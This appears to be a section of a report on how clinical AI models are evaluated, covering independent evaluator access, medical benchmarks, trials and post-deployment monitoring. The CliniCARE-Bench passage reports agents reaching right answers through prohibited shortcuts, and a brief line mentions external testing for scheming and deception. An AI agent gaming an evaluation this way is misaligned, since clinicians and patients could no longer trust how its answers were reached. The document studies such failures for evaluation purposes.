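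The reviewers also wanted an estimate of uncertainty for each answer. A doctor who reads two equally fluent answers can't tell which is more likely to be wrong. OpenAI's report included a chart comparing GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy on a multiple-choice test. The two matched closely before the final tuning and less closely afterwards. But a doctor can't use an overall chart to judge how far to trust a particular answer.

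The last of these complaints was about unannounced changes. If a developer changes a model without giving it a new version number, a hospital can't know whether last month's test still applies, and a regulator can't be sure what it is certifying. The complaint was only partly true of GPT-4. From launch, software developers could choose a dated version, which OpenAI supported for a limited time, but people using the ChatGPT website could not.

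The reviewers concluded that self-audit by the technology industry "is not sufficient", mainly because a company in a competitive market has reasons to overlook faults or leave them out of its report. They noted that early drafts of OpenAI's report had contained much more on toxic content. This may be an example of such an omission, but companies also cut drafts for length. The reviewers also argued that no single group, however honest, could find every bias in a model with so many uses. That argument applies equally to an outside group working alone.

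The reviewers acknowledged that they had limited access to GPT-4 and relied mainly on OpenAI's own documents. They reviewed a report and didn't independently test the model, so they could identify what OpenAI had left out but couldn't tell whether the missing information would have revealed a problem.

### Secrecy and access in 2026

OpenAI cited safety and competition as its reasons for withholding details of GPT-4. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly argues that some information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. These are good reasons not to publish everything, but much weaker reasons to withhold the facts that clinical researchers often need. A version number gives an attacker very little help, and a developer could say whether MedQA questions were in its training data without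 releasing the data.

Confidential access is a compromise that lets outsiders inspect sensitive material and publish their conclusions without publishing the material. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto the six evaluators' findings. It can require them to redact certain sensitive ones, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

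Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models before release. Its *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes some of this work as open-ended testing, in which outside teams use their own methods to assess a particular capability.

METR has far more access at Anthropic than the GPT-4 reviewers had at OpenAI. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture's independence is also less clear than METR's, because it is a consulting firm that earns money by helping organizations deploy AI.

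Anthropic's work with Accenture covers attempts to provoke harmful behavior, checks on whether models act as intended, and tests of safeguards. For GPT-5, OpenAI lists outside assessments of long autonomous tasks, scheming and deception, planning laboratory work, and cyberattacks. These assessments are not designed to test clinical performance, so a model could pass all of them and still give a patient the wrong dose.

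The same kind of access could still help answer Gallifant's questions. If a developer let evaluators search the training data, they could look for MedQA questions and report only how many they found. They would need clinicians to help choose what to look for.

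## Testing clinical models beyond exams, before and after deployment

Gallifant and Danielle Bitterman proposed in their 2025 *NEJM AI* editorial, "Humanity's Next Medical Exam", that the evaluation of clinical models include interactive questioning that goes beyond recall, practice in simulated settings under uncertainty, and continuous monitoring in real use.

In his 2024 papers, Gallifant looked for weaknesses that a good score might hide, such as trouble with brand names. In the 2025 editorial, he added a concern about how people can examine systems that outperform them.

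### The study that prompted the editorial

Gallifant and Bitterman were responding to a study in which AMIE, a conversational medical model from Google, outperformed medical trainees on questions about managing breast cancer. In the preprint, *Exploring Large Language Models for Specialist-level Oncology Care*, Palepu, Dhillon and colleagues (2024) asked AMIE for a treatment plan for each of 50 invented cases. AMIE could search the web and revise its first draft. Two internal medicine trainees, two first-year oncology fellows and two experienced oncologists answered the same questions, and five breast cancer specialists graded the plans.

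The specialists rated 76% of AMIE's plans as not harmful, compared with all of the experienced oncologists' plans and none of the trainees' or fellows'. Each group had only two doctors, so the zeros may reflect those four trainees and fellows more than trainees and fellows in general.

The experienced oncologists also got perfect marks on all 17 criteria in the results table. AMIE did worse overall, so the graders could still recognise its mistakes. But this test couldn't show that a future model was better than the oncologists, because they already have full marks.

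### One assistant in three settings

Suppose a cancer clinic wants an LLM to draft replies to patients who take hormone tablets after breast cancer surgery, with a nurse checking each draft. A woman on tamoxifen writes that her calf has been sore and swollen since yesterday. Tamoxifen raises the risk of blood clots, so someone should examine her that day.

An examiner can question the assistant about this case, basing each new question on its last answer. *Critique of impure reason* calls this interactive evaluation. The examiner might replace tamoxifen with letrozole, which carries a lower risk of clots. The woman still needs to be seen that day, but a model that has only learned to link "tamoxifen" with "clot" might tell her to rest her leg. The examiner could also insist that she has pulled a muscle, and see whether the assistant changes its answer. These questions test how well the assistant's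 reasoning holds up, but not whether it would find the facts itself, because the examiner supplies them all.

In a simulation, the assistant works in a copy of the clinic's software with invented patients, so its mistakes harm nobody. The woman's medication list includes tamoxifen, but a recent letter says her oncologist has switched her to letrozole. She is also breathless, which could mean a clot in her lungs, but she mentions this only if the assistant asks. The clinic has no free scan until Monday. A model that did well under questioning might still miss the letter, forget to ask about her breathing, or book the Monday scan instead of sending her to an emergency department.

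Real patients and staff behave in ways the designers of a simulation don't expect. A woman who has struggled on the stairs all week might say she is "no more breathless than usual". The nurses might read the first hundred drafts carefully and approve the next thousand at a glance. The developer might also release an update that doubles the number of people the model sends to the emergency department. Monitoring can reveal all of this, but only once patients are using the assistant, so the clinic needs the earlier tests too.

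*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized study, found that neither exam questions nor simulated users predicted how models would fail with real people. Models did better on exam questions than with people in 26 of 30 comparisons, and the two sets of results were largely uncorrelated. Models also did better with simulated users than with real ones, and the results for the two groups were only weakly correlated. A clinic could therefore run thousands of simulated conversations and still misjudge how its patients would fare.

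### Models that outperform physicians

Much of Gallifant's evidence comes from models released in 2023 or 2024, and some of it looks dated beside later results, such as the Harvard team's 2026 study in *Science*. NEJM Journal Watch describes another, in which AMIE beat unassisted physicians at listing the correct diagnosis in a test on more than 300 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. AMIE saw only the history of the illness, while the physicians also had the test results.

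*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* summarizes a bolder *JAMA* commentary by Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla, who argue that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians or teams of physicians and AI. If they are right, having a doctor check every decision could make care worse.

The objection holds against part of Gallifant's case, because the drug-name losses of 2024 are weak evidence about a 2026 model until someone repeats the test on it. But the editorial's later stages are still needed, and even the *Science* team called for prospective trials. The journal's cases are tidy write-ups published with their diagnoses, so some may have been in a model's training data. Doctors at work can also look things up and ask a colleague. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) similarly warns that many claims of "superhuman" performance rest on narrow benchmarks or controlled evaluations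 that leave out the incomplete information of everyday care.

### Newer tests on clinical work

Researchers have built several tests that are closer to clinical work than exams. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) combines 37 benchmarks that cover clinical decisions, notes, communication with patients, research and administration. It evaluates nine models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.85 for writing clinical notes but only from 0.53 to 0.63 for administrative work, so a hospital would need the result for its own task. The MedHELM team keeps 14 of the datasets private to stop them from leaking into training data.

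Other tests give the model tools and let it act as an agent, carrying out many steps by itself. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025) describes MedAgentBench, a simulated record system with 100 patients and 300 tasks, such as ordering tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, completing about 70% of the tasks, and the researchers saw a "surprising amount of improvement" in later models.

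Gallifant helped to supervise and set the direction of one such test, *MedBrowseComp* (Chen, Moreira and colleagues, 2025), which evaluated models on medical research and computer use. Shan Chen and Pedro Moreira did the experiments and led the writing. The team warns against reading the results as guarantees of clinical performance.

Of these tests, *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes the newest models. It has 75 tasks built from real patient data. In one type of task, an agent searches hospital records for errors that the researchers planted. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 43 tasks (57.3%), and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 38 each. The older Claude Opus 5 completed 24, which shows how quickly a result can go out of date. GPT-6 Astra passed all 11 tasks that involved building a statistical model to predict patient outcomes, but no agent passed more than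 3 of the 10 CT tasks or 2 of the 10 MRI tasks.

The low imaging scores partly reflect strict marking. To pass a CT task, an agent has to label every listed abnormality correctly. An agent with an independent 90% chance of getting each of ten labels right would pass only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Liu and colleagues compare the agents with reference labels and computer baselines rather than with physicians, so the scores can't be used to tell whether a radiologist would do better.

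### Right answers from poor investigations

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents investigate a patient's record properly as well as whether they reach the right answer. Its 750 cases use MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records. For each case, an agent answers yes or no, or reports that the data are missing or that the evidence is medically ambiguous.

Sixteen systems got between 65.3% and 76.1% of the cases right. The researchers then counted only correct answers reached without a prohibited shortcut, and the scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 72.7% to 57.9%, which moved it from among the leaders to below nearly all the Claude and OpenAI systems.

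In a shorter account of *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026) describe a patient with liver disease who became confused. The agents had to decide whether the record established the trigger. The patient had stopped taking a medicine that prevents such confusion, which could explain it, but also had fluid in the abdomen that nobody had tested for infection, the most dangerous possible trigger. The benchmark's answer is therefore that data are missing. Thirteen of the 16 systems chose another answer, and seven treated blood tests, urine tests and a chest X-ray as if they ruled out infection in the fluid.

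Some doctors might accept the missed medicine as the trigger, so this case partly tests whether an agent follows the benchmark's strict rule. More broadly, though, the systems gave a firm answer 21.3% to 55.3% of the time when the record called for deferring. Running them again helped little because they tended to repeat the same mistake.

### Who marks the test?

The concern about superior systems raised in the editorial already applies to these benchmarks, because their developers use AI for some of the marking. In MedHELM, three LLMs grade free-text answers. On 56 answers, their agreement with clinicians was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly above the clinicians' agreement with each other (0.43). The LLMs are therefore about as good as a second clinician, but clinicians disagree so much that this is a low standard.

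Three AI systems produced the answer key for CliniCARE-Bench, which makes it practical to mark 750 long cases. In a sample that clinicians checked, the key matched their judgments on 91% of the cases with a defined answer. But if all three systems make the same error, the key will contain that error, and a system that answers correctly will be marked wrong.

Checking the process can help, since a nurse can see whether the assistant opened the letter about letrozole even if the assistant is better at diagnosis. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, argue that benchmarks should assess reasoning, the safety of the process and the use of resources as well as the final output. Patients' outcomes provide another check, because doctors who can't tell which of two treatment plans is better can still compare how many patients recover under each.

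### Trials with patients and staff

Trials reported in 2026 had mixed results. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, reports that summaries drafted by AI from hospital records reduced safety risks and won clinicians' approval. Neurosurgery patients who received plain-language AI summaries before a consultation reported better interactions, according to Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations*.

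In Kenyan primary care, by contrast, giving clinicians advice from GPT-4o didn't significantly reduce treatment failure within 14 days. Pkhakadze (2026), in *Key Finding*, headlines this as "no benefit", but a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a small benefit. This was also a harder test than those in the other two studies, because good advice improves a patient's health only if the clinician follows it and the treatment works, and many common illnesses clear up anyway.

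Staff may also ignore a tool that helps them. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) describes a trial in which doctors ignored a generative AI assistant, a problem that testing the model alone could not have revealed.

A test of diagnostic accuracy doesn't measure what a model's advice would cost. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that, across 200 cases, the tests and referrals LLMs recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. Some of the extra tests might have caught disease that the physicians missed, so the higher cost alone doesn't prove waste. Simulations can take cost into account. SDBench, described in *Critique of impure reason*, turns 304 published cases into exercises in which the model must ask questions and pay for each test before it gives a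 diagnosis.

### Monitoring after launch

Reviews cited in *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* found that post-deployment assessment is often missing. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital that began with 28 physicians and later reached 1,028 users, who held 14,910 conversations in five months. The volume of feedback fell after the pilot, even as use spread, and Yuksel concludes that hospitals need automated monitoring in addition to user feedback.

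Checking random replies by hand is a slow way to find rare errors:

P(finding at least one dangerous reply) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here p is the share of replies that are dangerous and n is the number that staff check. Suppose one in 1,000 of the cancer clinic's replies is dangerous and the nurses recheck 100 a week. They have about a 10% chance of finding at least one in the first week, and need about 30 weeks for a 95% chance. The developer may have replaced the model by then.

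*Large language models require a new form of oversight* recommends that LLMs and other automated measures screen the output often and that people review the flagged cases. This would find many errors sooner, but a screening model could miss errors for the same reasons the assistant makes them, so the clinic should still check some output at random.

*How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* argues that hospitals should require a traceable approval for each new version of a model, along with regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change. The cancer clinic could rerun its simulated patients before every update.

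### The cost of waiting

Trials take so long that the models they test are often old by the time the results are reported. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Pkhakadze reported the Kenyan result in September 2026. A hospital that demanded a full trial of every version might never use a current one.

A trial can deal with this by including the updates. *Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management* is the protocol for a trial of an LLM that advises patients after a heart procedure. Researchers read every conversation daily, two clinical experts check a random 20% of the answers each week, and the team uses the errors to update the system weekly. The trial will test the model together with these reviews and updates, so a good result wouldn't apply to a hospital that installed the same model but skipped the reviews.

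Delay can also harm patients. If the London result holds elsewhere, hospitals that wait will go on sending patients home with riskier summaries. Stanford HAI's article cites a projected global shortage of more than 10 million healthcare workers by 2030, and where patients can't see a doctor at all, even a fallible model may be better than nothing. How much evidence to require should depend on the care patients have now. If the cancer clinic's nurses already answer within an hour, the clinic can wait for a trial. If messages sit unread for a week, the woman with the swollen calf is already in danger without the assistant.

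A hospital group can reduce the downsides of waiting by randomizing the order in which its clinics start using a model. Few groups can train all their staff at once, so some clinics will start later anyway. If the group draws lots to decide which clinics go first, it can compare their patients with those at the clinics still waiting, and stop the rollout if patients at the early clinics do worse.
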